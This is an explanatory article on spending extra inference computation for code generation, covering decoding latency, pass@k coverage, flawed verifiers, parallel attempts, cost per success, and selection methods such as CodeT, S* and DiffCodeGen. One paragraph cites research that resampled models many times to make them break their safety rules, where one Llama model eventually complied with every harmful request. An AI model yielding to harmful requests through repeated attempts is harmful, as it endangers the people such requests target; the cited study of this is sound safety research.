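# Spending more computation at inference to get better code from language models: the evidence on quality, waiting time and energy

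## How a model spends extra computation on a programming task

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Programmers use these models to write functions, repair bugs and carry out longer jobs in which the model also runs commands. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, and inference is the running of the trained model afterwards.

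Inference-time scaling spends more computation on each task to get a better answer, without changing the model's weights. Raschka (2026), in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, uses the term for a family of methods and notes that every major provider now relies on some version of it. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, write it as a function F(f, x; c), where f is the model with its weights frozen, x is the task, and c is a budget, which may count samples, reasoning steps, rounds of checking or calls to outside tools. At some baseline value of c, the function is ordinary inference.

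The practical question is how much quality improves with each minute, dollar or joule added by raising c. Li and Wang (2025), in *Reasoning as a Resource*, describe a tension in code generation among correctness, token use and latency, which is the time a user waits from request to finished result. They object that the usual scores report only correctness, so two models can tie on a benchmark even though one gave a short answer and the other first wrote out a long chain of reasoning.

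### Why long reasoning is slow

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. In prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. In decoding, it produces the output one token at a time, because each token depends on all those before it. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that users therefore wait longer for longer outputs.

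To produce each token during decoding, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), it uses them once before the next step, which leaves its arithmetic units idle. The same paper gives the standard bound on speed as min(P, B × I), where P is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, B is the rate at which memory delivers data, and I is the number of operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches. Prefill has a high I because the chip reads the weights once for all the input tokens. Decoding for a single user has a very low I, so B limits its speed and a faster arithmetic unit hardly helps.

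Ma and Patterson list the newest memory stacks at 2,048 gigabytes per second, so a chip with eight of them can read about 16 terabytes per second. If a model has to read 160 gigabytes of weights for every token it generates, one such chip needs at least about 10 milliseconds per token, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning take more than three minutes. If the same 20,000 tokens arrive as input, the chip can process them all in a single pass over the weights. Spreading the model over several chips adds bandwidth, but the chips must then exchange small messages at every token, and the delay of those messages is another bottleneck. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's processors rose 17-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their arithmetic speed rose 80-fold.

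Operators use some of the idle capacity by batching, which means serving several requests on the same hardware at once so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every request. Batching increases a chip's total output but does not shorten the sequence of tokens each user waits for. Its benefit is limited because each request has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip must read again for every token. Decoding therefore also slows as the text gets longer.

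*Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that, in its measurements, models that write out reasoning before they answer ran almost entirely in the decoding regime, where they generate tokens one at a time, and that memory was the constraint. Engineers sometimes quote latency as the time to the first token, which suits a chat window, but someone waiting for a bug fix cares about the time to the last token.

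### One bug, three ways to spend more

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug in its username check. The check compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so the check accepted names that ended with one. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. Two classes in the same file contain the pattern, one for ASCII names and one for names in any script, so a complete fix changes two lines. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the whole change.

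Suppose a user asks a model to fix a bug and reports only that names ending in a line break are accepted. The model itself can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes and decides when to call it again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The documentation of OpenHands, one such harness, describes its basic unit of work as a single reasoning cycle, in which the harness queries the model, executes the actions it asks for and keeps the results for the next query. A step is one call to the model together with the tool actions it triggers. An attempt runs from the first prompt to the submitted patch and may take one step or hundreds.

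The simplest way to use more computation is to let the model reason longer before it acts. With little reasoning, it might open the file, change the first `$` it finds and stop. With more, it can write out what `$` does in Python, check whether other code shares the pattern, and plan to change both classes. Many current models have a reasoning effort setting for this, which developers train them to follow. The extra tokens are all generated by decoding, one after another, and they can be wasted. Niu and colleagues list overthinking and early errors that carry through the rest of the chain as the typical failures of long reasoning.

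Another approach is to make several independent attempts and choose one. The harness might start five attempts from the same report. Because the model picks its tokens with some randomness, the attempts can differ. Two may change only the ASCII class, one may strip the line break somewhere else in the program, and two may repair both classes. A verifier then chooses among them without access to the correct answer. It may be a set of tests, a second model trained to score patches, or a count of which programs agree with one another. Niu and colleagues observe that a verifier cannot recover a good solution if none of the attempts contains one.

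The model can also write code, run it and revise it. It writes a short script that submits a name with a line break, runs it against the old code and sees that the name is accepted. It edits the ASCII class and runs the script again. That class now rejects the name, but a second check shows that the Unicode class still accepts it, so the model edits that class too and then runs the project's existing tests. Each step depends on the result of the one before. *You don't need long context* (2026) similarly describes software work as exploration, implementation and validation that form long sequences of interdependent actions. The history grows at every step, and without a prefix cache to keep the earlier results, the model would have to process all of it again at each call.

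Only the independent attempts can run side by side from start to finish. Reasoning has to run in order because each token needs the previous ones, and the loop has to run in order because the model cannot respond to an error message that does not exist yet. (Within one step there is some room: a harness can read two files at the same moment.) For a single attempt, then, latency is a sum over its steps:

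latency = sum over steps of (prefill + decoding + running the tools)

When a model makes several attempts in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one and then for the verifier. Five attempts that last 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 minutes would take 30 minutes one after another, but only 10 in parallel, plus the time to choose between them. The bill covers all five either way. Parallel attempts can therefore improve quality with little extra waiting, though they still use the money and energy of every attempt, while a longer chain of reasoning or revision takes more time, money and energy.

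Real systems freely combine repeated attempts, multi-step loops and longer reasoning. For example, a system can make five attempts at a task, each a loop of forty steps with a long stretch of reasoning in every step. A higher effort setting also often makes a model act more as well as reason more. This makes it hard to tell which kind of extra computation produced an improvement.

### What running the code can settle

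These methods suit code unusually well because a computer can execute it, and no comparable check exists for an essay or a legal opinion. A model can find out what `$` matches in a fraction of a second by running a line of code. Tests can filter out most of a batch of bad patches without a human reading them, and the model can use error messages to decide where to look next. Anthropic similarly notes that software is fairly easy to grade, because one can check whether it runs and whether the tests pass.

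Passing a test shows only that the program gave the right results on the inputs the test tried. Visible tests are those the system can use while it works: the examples in a problem statement, the tests already in the project, or tests the model writes for itself. Researchers hold back hidden tests and run them on the submitted program afterwards. If the only visible test for the username bug tries a line break on the ASCII class, both the half-finished patch and the complete one pass, so the system can't tell them apart during the attempt. The half-finished patch would fail a hidden test that tries both classes.

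Two measures follow from this, both normally scored with hidden tests. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, even if the system cannot tell which one. If one of five patches repairs both classes but the verifier picks another, the task counts towards coverage even though the user still gets a broken login page. High coverage therefore shows that correct programs were produced, but not whether the system could recognise them or how long the user waited.

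Hidden tests can reject correct code and accept incorrect code. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks from a popular benchmark that one of its models did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of another benchmark, reports that human reviewers chose thin tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The experiments nearly always count code as correct if it passes the hidden tests, so a difference of a few points between two methods can be much smaller than the error in the tests.

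### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four sets of tasks.

LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained problems from programming contests. An early version (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) has 511 problems, with about 17 tests each. The model is given a few example tests and graded on hidden ones. Each problem is labeled with its publication date, so researchers can restrict a comparison to problems published after a model's training ended.

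SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, which the model must fix by editing the existing codebase. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that a patch must pass both hidden tests that failed before the original repair and tests that already passed. Most of the tasks are small, and by now solutions have leaked into models' training data. The username bug is one of these tasks, and when OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash little more than its task number, the model reproduced the repair from memory.

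*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses the same format for larger changes. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public. The reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark but withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

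Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line tasks, such as compiling software, training a small model or configuring a server. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the 89 tasks in version 2.0, each of which has an instruction, an isolated computing environment, a test suite and a reference solution. Version 2.1 fixed 28 of them, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists a top score of 87.4%, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached in September 2026.

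Terminal-Bench scores can also depend heavily on the budget for each task. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept the OpenAI model fixed on version 2.1 and swapped one harness for another, and accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap closed when they raised the budget for each task, so they attributed the loss to time rather than ability. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since given every task in version 4.0 a limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely reach. Token use still varies widely on that version. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, while its Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

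## What simple models of repeated attempts predict

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a given task produces a correct program. If every attempt has this same chance and no attempt influences another, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage, the chance that at least one of them is correct, is the remainder:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3, coverage is 30% after one attempt, 83% after five and 97% after ten. The kth attempt adds p(1 − p)^(k − 1), so each attempt adds less than the one before, and the fifth adds only about 7 percentage points. The number of attempts needed depends heavily on p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three problems that Codex, an early code-writing model, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. By the coverage formula, reaching 95% coverage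 would take 2, 17 and 598 attempts respectively.

The value of p depends on the model, the task and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. At the higher temperature each program is less likely to be correct, but the programs differ more from one another, which makes it more likely that at least one in a hundred works.

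### Estimating coverage from recorded attempts

Experimenters don't know p exactly, so they make n attempts at a task, count the c correct ones and estimate the coverage for some k no larger than n. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. This happens because the failure probability (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so an underestimate of p raises it by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it.

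Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering every possible group of k attempts among the n recorded ones, and taking the share of groups that contain at least one correct program:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures. If one of five attempts is correct and k is 3, four of the ten possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 60%. Putting 1/5 into the simple formula gives 49%. The estimator is unbiased because each group of k independent attempts has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures, so the expected fraction of such groups is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem for values of k up to 100, then averaged over the problems. Making only k attempts per problem and checking whether any succeeded would also be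 right on average, but much noisier.

### Why coverage grows slowly across a benchmark

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, with one attempt at each. If every problem had the same 28.8% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts at each would have solved 97% of them. Codex solved 70.2% with a hundred attempts at each.

The gap arises because some problems are far harder than others. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have p = 0.58 and half have p = 0.02. The average is 0.3, as in the first example, but five attempts now give a coverage of 54% instead of 83%, because the model solves nearly all the easy tasks but only a tenth of the hard ones. Reaching 82% takes about fifty attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average success rate into the simple formula gives an upper limit, which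 coverage reaches only if all tasks are equally hard. The shortfall can be large in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses data on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. Equal difficulty would imply 96% coverage at ten attempts, but the measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A different model may not help much, since the solve rates of Llama and a second small model, Gemma-7B, had a correlation of 0.80.

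How fast coverage grows depends on how many tasks have a p close to zero. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k, which is the expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts, is 1/(k + 1). That leaves 10% of tasks unsolved after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. Each tenfold reduction in the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts, so the share falls as a power law, even though the chance of failure on any single task falls exponentially, by a constant factor with each attempt.

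*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), then for large k the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−b). (The theorem concerns the negative logarithm of coverage, which is nearly equal to the unsolved share when that share is small.) The even spread is the case b = 1. When b is smaller, more tasks have p close to zero and the unsolved share falls more slowly. Halving it takes twice as many attempts if b = 1, four times as many if b = 0.5 and sixteen times as many if b = 0.25. After k attempts the model has probably solved the tasks with p well above 1/k, and most of the remaining tasks have p below that, so each further multiplication of the number of attempts only reaches the next hardest tasks.

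They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average can only come from such a concentration of very hard tasks. They tested the explanation on records of small models attempting 128 mathematics problems, and of repeated attempts to make larger models break their safety rules on 159 harmful requests. In both sets, the failure rate on each item fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the averages mostly followed power laws. The exception was a Llama model that complied with every request within the sampling budget. It had no group of near-impossible items, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law would predict. Neither set contains programming tasks, but the argument depends only on how p is distributed, and the Codex figures fit it.

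Tasks with p = 0 stay unsolved however many attempts the model makes, so coverage levels off at the share of tasks it can solve at all. A limited experiment can hardly distinguish these tasks from those with p = 0.0001, which makes long-range forecasts unreliable. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that at large k it makes almost no difference whether an ordinary task has p = 0.25 or 0.75, and proposes allocating most of the measurement budget to the hardest tasks. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per task do not in general determine coverage beyond n attempts, even with unlimited tasks. For example, suppose a model makes one attempt at each task and succeeds on 30%. With more attempts, coverage will approach 100% if every task has p = 0.3, but will stay at 30% if 30% of the tasks have p = 1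 and the rest have p = 0. Any forecast of coverage beyond the number of attempts made therefore depends partly on an assumed distribution of difficulty.

The same spread in task difficulty limits how precisely repeated attempts can measure a benchmark score. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey statistics, in which n attempts at one task count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent observations, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task. In the benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, ρ is about 0.37, so even a thousand attempts per task count as fewer than three independent observations. Adding tasks is therefore a better way to make the average more reliable than adding attempts.

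### What a flawed check lets through

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the success rate of a system in which an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best program. A real verifier sometimes accepts wrong programs and rejects correct ones. Suppose it accepts correct programs at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Among all attempts, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted program is correct is therefore

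pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression. If the harness keeps trying until the verifier accepts a program, a larger budget makes it more likely that the user gets one, but each accepted program is as likely to be wrong as before. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances put an upper limit on accuracy, however much computation is used.

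If a verifier accepts every correct program (t = 1) and one wrong program in ten (f = 0.1), the ceiling is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or 81%, when p = 0.3, and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or 34%, when p = 0.05. Iyengar gives the exact result for a limited budget of k attempts. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt, the probability that the user receives a correct program is the ceiling times 1 − (1 − s)^k. The table applies this formula to both values of p. In the remaining share of runs, the verifier accepts nothing.

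| p | Attempts allowed | Coverage | User gets a correct program | User gets a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 30% | 30% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 83% | 73% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 50 | 100% | 81% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 23% | 19% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 92% | 34% | 65% |

On the harder task, fifty attempts almost always produce at least one correct program, but the user usually ends up with a wrong one. If a verifier accepts correct programs at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f. Here that ratio is ten, so odds of 3 to 7 become 30 to 7, and odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19. When p = 0.05, an accepted program is 95% likely to be correct only if the verifier accepts fewer than 0.3% of wrong programs. Rejecting correct programs does less damage. If f = 0, a low t only increases the number of attempts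 needed, but if f is above zero, it also lowers the ceiling on the chance that an accepted program is correct.

A weaker model may therefore be unable to match a stronger one by making more attempts. If the weaker model's ceiling is 81% and the stronger model succeeds 85% of the time on its first attempt, no number of extra attempts will close the gap. Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models' wrong programs passed the tests more often, which lowers their ceiling further.

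The ceiling is constant for a single task, but on a mixed set of tasks, programs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct. The model solves the easy tasks early, so a task on which the verifier has already rejected several programs is probably hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of the problems are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. As a result, 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If delivering a bug does as much harm as delivering a correct program does good, the third attempt does more harm than good, even ignoring the computation used. If a bug does twice as much harm, the second attempt does too. *Mining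 or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts needed to get an answer accepted.

A single value of f also doesn't show that a verifier tends to repeat its mistakes. With the ASCII-only test for the username bug, f is 1 for every half-finished patch, and rerunning the test doesn't change that. Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight such judges. A majority vote over several verdicts raises the ceiling only if it multiplies the acceptance rate of correct programs by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. When most judges make the same mistake, the vote can lower the ceiling.

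Choosing the result that most attempts agree on also has a limit. Bay and Yearick explain that the vote converges on the model's most common answer. If 30% of the programs are correct and the wrong ones all behave differently from one another, the correct group wins. But if 40% share the same mistake, more attempts only make the wrong choice more certain.

### Waiting in sequence or in parallel

The time that parallel attempts save and the machine time they use depend on when the harness stops them. Suppose that a harness may make up to five attempts with p = 0.3 each, and that a perfect check takes no time. The attempts' durations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 minutes, in which short durations are common and long ones increasingly rare. The user has an 83% chance of getting a correct program under any arrangement of the attempts.

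When attempts run in sequence, the harness starts another only if all the earlier ones have failed. The expected number of attempts is 1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴, or about 2.77. At 4 minutes each, the expected wait is 11.1 minutes.

In parallel, all five start together. With five exponential durations running, the first attempt finishes after 4/5 of a minute on average. The other four then need another 4/4 of a minute on average before one of them finishes, and so on down to the last, which takes 4 more minutes alone. If the user has to wait for all of them, the expected wait is

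4 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 9.1 minutes

This is hardly better than running in sequence. But the harness can also check each program as it arrives and cancel the others at the first success. Each stage of the wait then happens only if every attempt that finished before it has failed, so the terms shrink by a factor of 0.7 each time:

4 × (1/5 + 0.7/4 + 0.7²/3 + 0.7³/2 + 0.7⁴) = 3.8 minutes

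A stage with j attempts running lasts 4/j minutes on average and occupies j machines, so it uses an average of 4 minutes of machine time whatever j is. The expected number of stages is again 2.77, so the expected total machine time is 11.1 minutes, the same as when the attempts run in sequence.

| Arrangement | Expected wait | Expected machine time |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, stopping at the first success | 11.1 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
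| In parallel, waiting for all five | 9.1 minutes | 20 minutes |
| In parallel, cancelling the rest at the first success | 3.8 minutes | 11.1 minutes |

In this example cancellation cuts the wait by almost two thirds without using any more machine time. This result depends on the exponential distribution, which is memoryless. An attempt that has already run for three minutes has the same expected time left as one that has just started, so cancelling it loses no progress. Real coding agents do make progress, since they have to read files and find the relevant code before they can write a patch. If every attempt took exactly 4 minutes, all five would finish together and use 20 minutes of machine time for a 4-minute wait. Real durations can also vary more than an exponential distribution predicts. If nine attempts in ten take 1 minute and the tenth gets stuck and takes 31, the average is still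 4 minutes, but parallel attempts with cancellation need only about 9.3 minutes of machine time.

The example also treats success as independent of duration. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that correct outputs were shorter than incorrect ones in every workload it examined, and that harder inputs led to longer outputs. If correct attempts tend to finish early, the harness gets its first success sooner and the parallel wait falls further. On a task the model cannot solve, no attempt is cancelled, so the user waits 9.1 minutes in parallel or 20 in sequence, and the machines run for a total of 20 minutes either way.

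The attempts are also not independent in practice. They share the task and the model, so if one misreads the issue, the others are likely to do the same. Five parallel attempts can therefore all fail more often than the formula implies. When attempts run in sequence, the harness can tell the next one what went wrong, which may raise p. Parallel attempts may also slow one another down if they compete for the same hardware. Each has to process the task description and the files it opens, even if the harness cancels it a minute later.

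A flawed check makes early cancellation even riskier. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being correct (p = 0.3) and the check accepts 10% of wrong programs (f = 0.1), 19% of accepted programs are wrong. The harness may then cancel a correct attempt because a wrong program passed first. Letting all five attempts finish may leave several accepted programs to compare.

### Putting a price on attempts and waiting

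Comparing a cheap method that often fails with an expensive one that usually works requires a common measure. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, use cost per success:

cost per success = expected cost of an attempt / probability that it succeeds

If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds with probability p = 0.3, dividing the cost by the probability gives $3.33 per success. The same calculation works for a whole procedure. Making up to five attempts in sequence, and stopping when a perfect check finds a correct one, costs $2.77 on average and succeeds 83% of the time, so the cost per success is again $3.33. Always running all five attempts costs $5 for the same 83% success rate, or about $6 per success.

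The average cost per success over a benchmark can hide very expensive tasks. In the example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, it is $3.33 overall but $50 on the hard half. The measure also adds no cost for wrong programs that the verifier accepts. With t = 1, the cost per success for attempts made in sequence is $3.33 whether f is 0 or 0.1, because accepting a wrong program ends the spending early, which offsets the lost success. But when f is 0.1, 17% of users receive a program with a hidden bug.

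Weinberger and Hozez report latency separately instead of converting it into dollars. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, put a price on it by adding the user's time at an hourly wage w to the provider's bill, which they call the API cost:

total cost = API cost + w × output tokens / (3600 × tokens per second)

The output tokens include the model's reasoning. Dividing them by the speed gives the decoding time in seconds, and dividing by 3600 converts it to hours. Sun and colleagues set w at $33.54, the mean hourly wage in the United States. At that rate, generating 20,000 tokens at 50 per second takes 400 seconds and adds about $3.73 to the cost.

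This formula assumes that the user can do nothing else while waiting. Someone who works on another task while the agent runs loses less, and someone who runs it overnight may lose nothing. But the formula counts only decoding time, and leaves out the time spent processing the input, queueing and running tools. For parallel attempts, it should use elapsed time instead of the token count, because adding up the tokens from five simultaneous attempts would count the same minutes five times.

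With that change, the formula can settle some choices in the timing example. At $33.54 an hour, a minute of waiting costs about 56 cents. Running five attempts in parallel to the end saves the user about 2 minutes compared with running them in sequence, worth $1.10, but uses nearly 9 more minutes of machine time, so it is worthwhile only if machine time costs less than about 12 cents a minute. Cancelling the remaining attempts at the first success saves 7.3 minutes, worth about $4.08, and under the example's assumptions uses no extra machine time.

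## Experiments that draw many programs and choose one

DeepMind's AlphaCode set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. For each programming-contest problem, it generated up to a million programs and discarded about 99% of them because they failed the example tests in the problem statement. It grouped the rest by their outputs on new inputs written by a second model, and submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) report in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that this method solved 34.2% of a held-out set of problems.

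*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the example tests with tests written by the model. Using them to choose among 100 programs per HumanEval exercise raised the share of exercises solved by a version of Codex from 47.0% to 65.8%. Coverage, the share of exercises for which at least one of the 100 programs was correct, was 92.1%. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) applied repeated sampling to real repositories. Making 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller relative of SWE-bench Verified, raised coverage from 15.9% to 56%. On mathematics problems, where the system had no tests to run, coverage passed 95% after 10,000 samples, but the results of choosing an answer by voting or with scoring models stopped improving after a few hundred.

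Newer models have beaten these scores with a single attempt. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, found that GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 88.5% of LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an open model that resolves about 71% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. Recent experiments draw between 3 and 32 candidates instead of thousands, and most of the research has gone into choosing among them.

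### How a system can choose

Of the five attempts at the username bug described earlier, two fix only the ASCII class, two repair the bug completely, and one strips the line break somewhere else in the program. A visible test that submits an English name ending in a line break, and passes only if the site rejects it, would rule out only the last attempt, which makes the site remove the line break and accept the name.

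A model can write further tests from the bug report, each with an input and the expected result. A test with a Cyrillic name would be enough to choose between the programs here, provided the model writes one with the correct expected result. But a model that misinterpreted the task when writing the code may well do so again when writing the tests. To address this, CodeT groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. A wrong test then has little effect unless many programs pass it.

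A trained scoring model takes the task and one program as input and returns a score without running the program. The system submits the program with the highest score. Developers train such models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task.

Choosing by agreement requires inputs but no expected results. The system runs every candidate on the same inputs and picks one from the largest group of candidates that produce the same outputs. With only English names as inputs, the four remaining username patches form a single group. Adding a Cyrillic name splits them into two groups of two, so neither group is larger.

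S*, a method by Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), searches directly for the deciding input. It first tries to revise each candidate until it passes the visible tests. Then it compares candidates in pairs, asking a model for inputs on which the two are likely to differ, running both programs on those inputs, and having the model choose based on the outputs. Once it has found the Cyrillic name, the model only has to decide whether the site should accept that name, which is much easier than judging two whole patches. With S*, GPT-4o mini scored 3.7 points higher on LiveCodeBench than o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

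Selection still falls short of coverage. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, retested two of these approaches with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LiveCodeBench. A single program was correct 26.0% of the time, and 32 programs gave a coverage of 35.9%. CodeT-style selection reached 29.1%, about a third of the possible improvement, and a scoring model reached 27.4%. The scoring model did better with only four candidates, at 29.7%. Each additional candidate is another chance for a wrong program to get the top score, so a larger pool can lead an unreliable scoring model to worse selections.

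### DiffCodeGen

The method that He and colleagues published in May 2026, DiffCodeGen, chooses by agreement and gets its inputs from a standard software-testing tool instead of a language model. It has five steps:

1. The model writes 18 programs from the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. The system picks one of them at random and runs a fuzzer on it for a minute. A fuzzer feeds a program a stream of altered inputs and keeps those that reach parts of the code no earlier input had reached.
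3. It runs all 18 programs on the inputs it has kept and records their outputs and errors.
4. It measures the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which their results differ. Starting with each program on its own, it keeps merging the two groups with the smallest average distance until two groups are left.
5. It returns the program at the centre of the larger group, which is the one with the smallest total distance to the others in it.

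If thirteen programs produce the same output on every input and five crash on an empty list, the system returns one of the thirteen. It doesn't need the correct outputs to make this choice.

He and colleagues describe the selection as free of extra model calls, which is nearly true. A complete script can read the fuzzer's random bytes directly, but a function needs them converted into arguments, and a language model writes the small program that does this. This conversion worked for about 94.5% of the functions. When it fails, the system returns the program it picked in step 2.

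They compared DiffCodeGen with two methods that use a model for selection. One has the model write tests and takes a vote. The other, SkyCoder, is S* without the visible tests, so the comparison doesn't measure S* as its developers designed it. All three methods chose from 18 candidates per problem. The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Model | One program | Vote on generated tests | SkyCoder | DiffCodeGen |
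|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4 | 37.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44.8 | 50.8 | 46.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47.4 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 54.4 |

DiffCodeGen scored highest on three of these four models and lost to voting on the 14B model. On the 32B model, both rival methods did worse than generating a single program, so drawing 18 candidates and selecting one with either method wasted computation. In tests without the rival methods, DiffCodeGen raised GPT-4.1 mini from 64.6% to 73.2% and GPT-5 nano from 88.5% to 91.2%. On a later release of the benchmark, the gains from sampling were smaller, between 1.5 and 5.7 points, and the results of three repeated runs stayed within a point of one another.

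Most of the improvement came from the first eight candidates. GPT-4.1 nano solved 47.4% of the problems with one program, 51.9% with four candidates, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with eighteen, so the last ten added only 0.6 points. The division into two groups accounted for little of the gain, since returning the most central of all 18 programs without grouping gave 53.4%.

#### Checking the savings in time and tokens

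On a local server running Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, DiffCodeGen took 47 minutes to complete the whole benchmark, while voting took 2.7 hours. The paper calls this one-fifth of the time, but it is 29%. With GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API, DiffCodeGen took 22 minutes and SkyCoder took 9.9 hours. The paper gives this as about 5%, but it is just under 4%. Because the two comparisons use different competing methods, they do not show that DiffCodeGen saves more time through an API than on a local machine.

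A user with one problem would wait longer than the benchmark's average time per problem. Spread over the 511 problems, 47 minutes comes to 5.5 seconds each, but only because a machine with 128 processor threads fuzzed many programs at once. Someone who asks for a single program has to wait for the candidates and then for the full minute of fuzzing. For a short contest problem, that minute could easily be longer than the time the model needs to write the code.

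DiffCodeGen saves mostly input tokens. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it used 1.1 million, compared with 6.9 million for voting and 27.2 million for SkyCoder, because those two methods feed the candidates back into the model. The low figure also depends on a prefix cache, which lets the server process the prompt shared by all 18 samples only once. A variant that rewords the prompt 18 times (adding typing errors, for instance, or a sentence about the weather) used 6.9 million input tokens. Output tokens take far more time than input tokens, and DiffCodeGen saved only about 1 million of them compared with voting and 0.6 million compared with SkyCoder.

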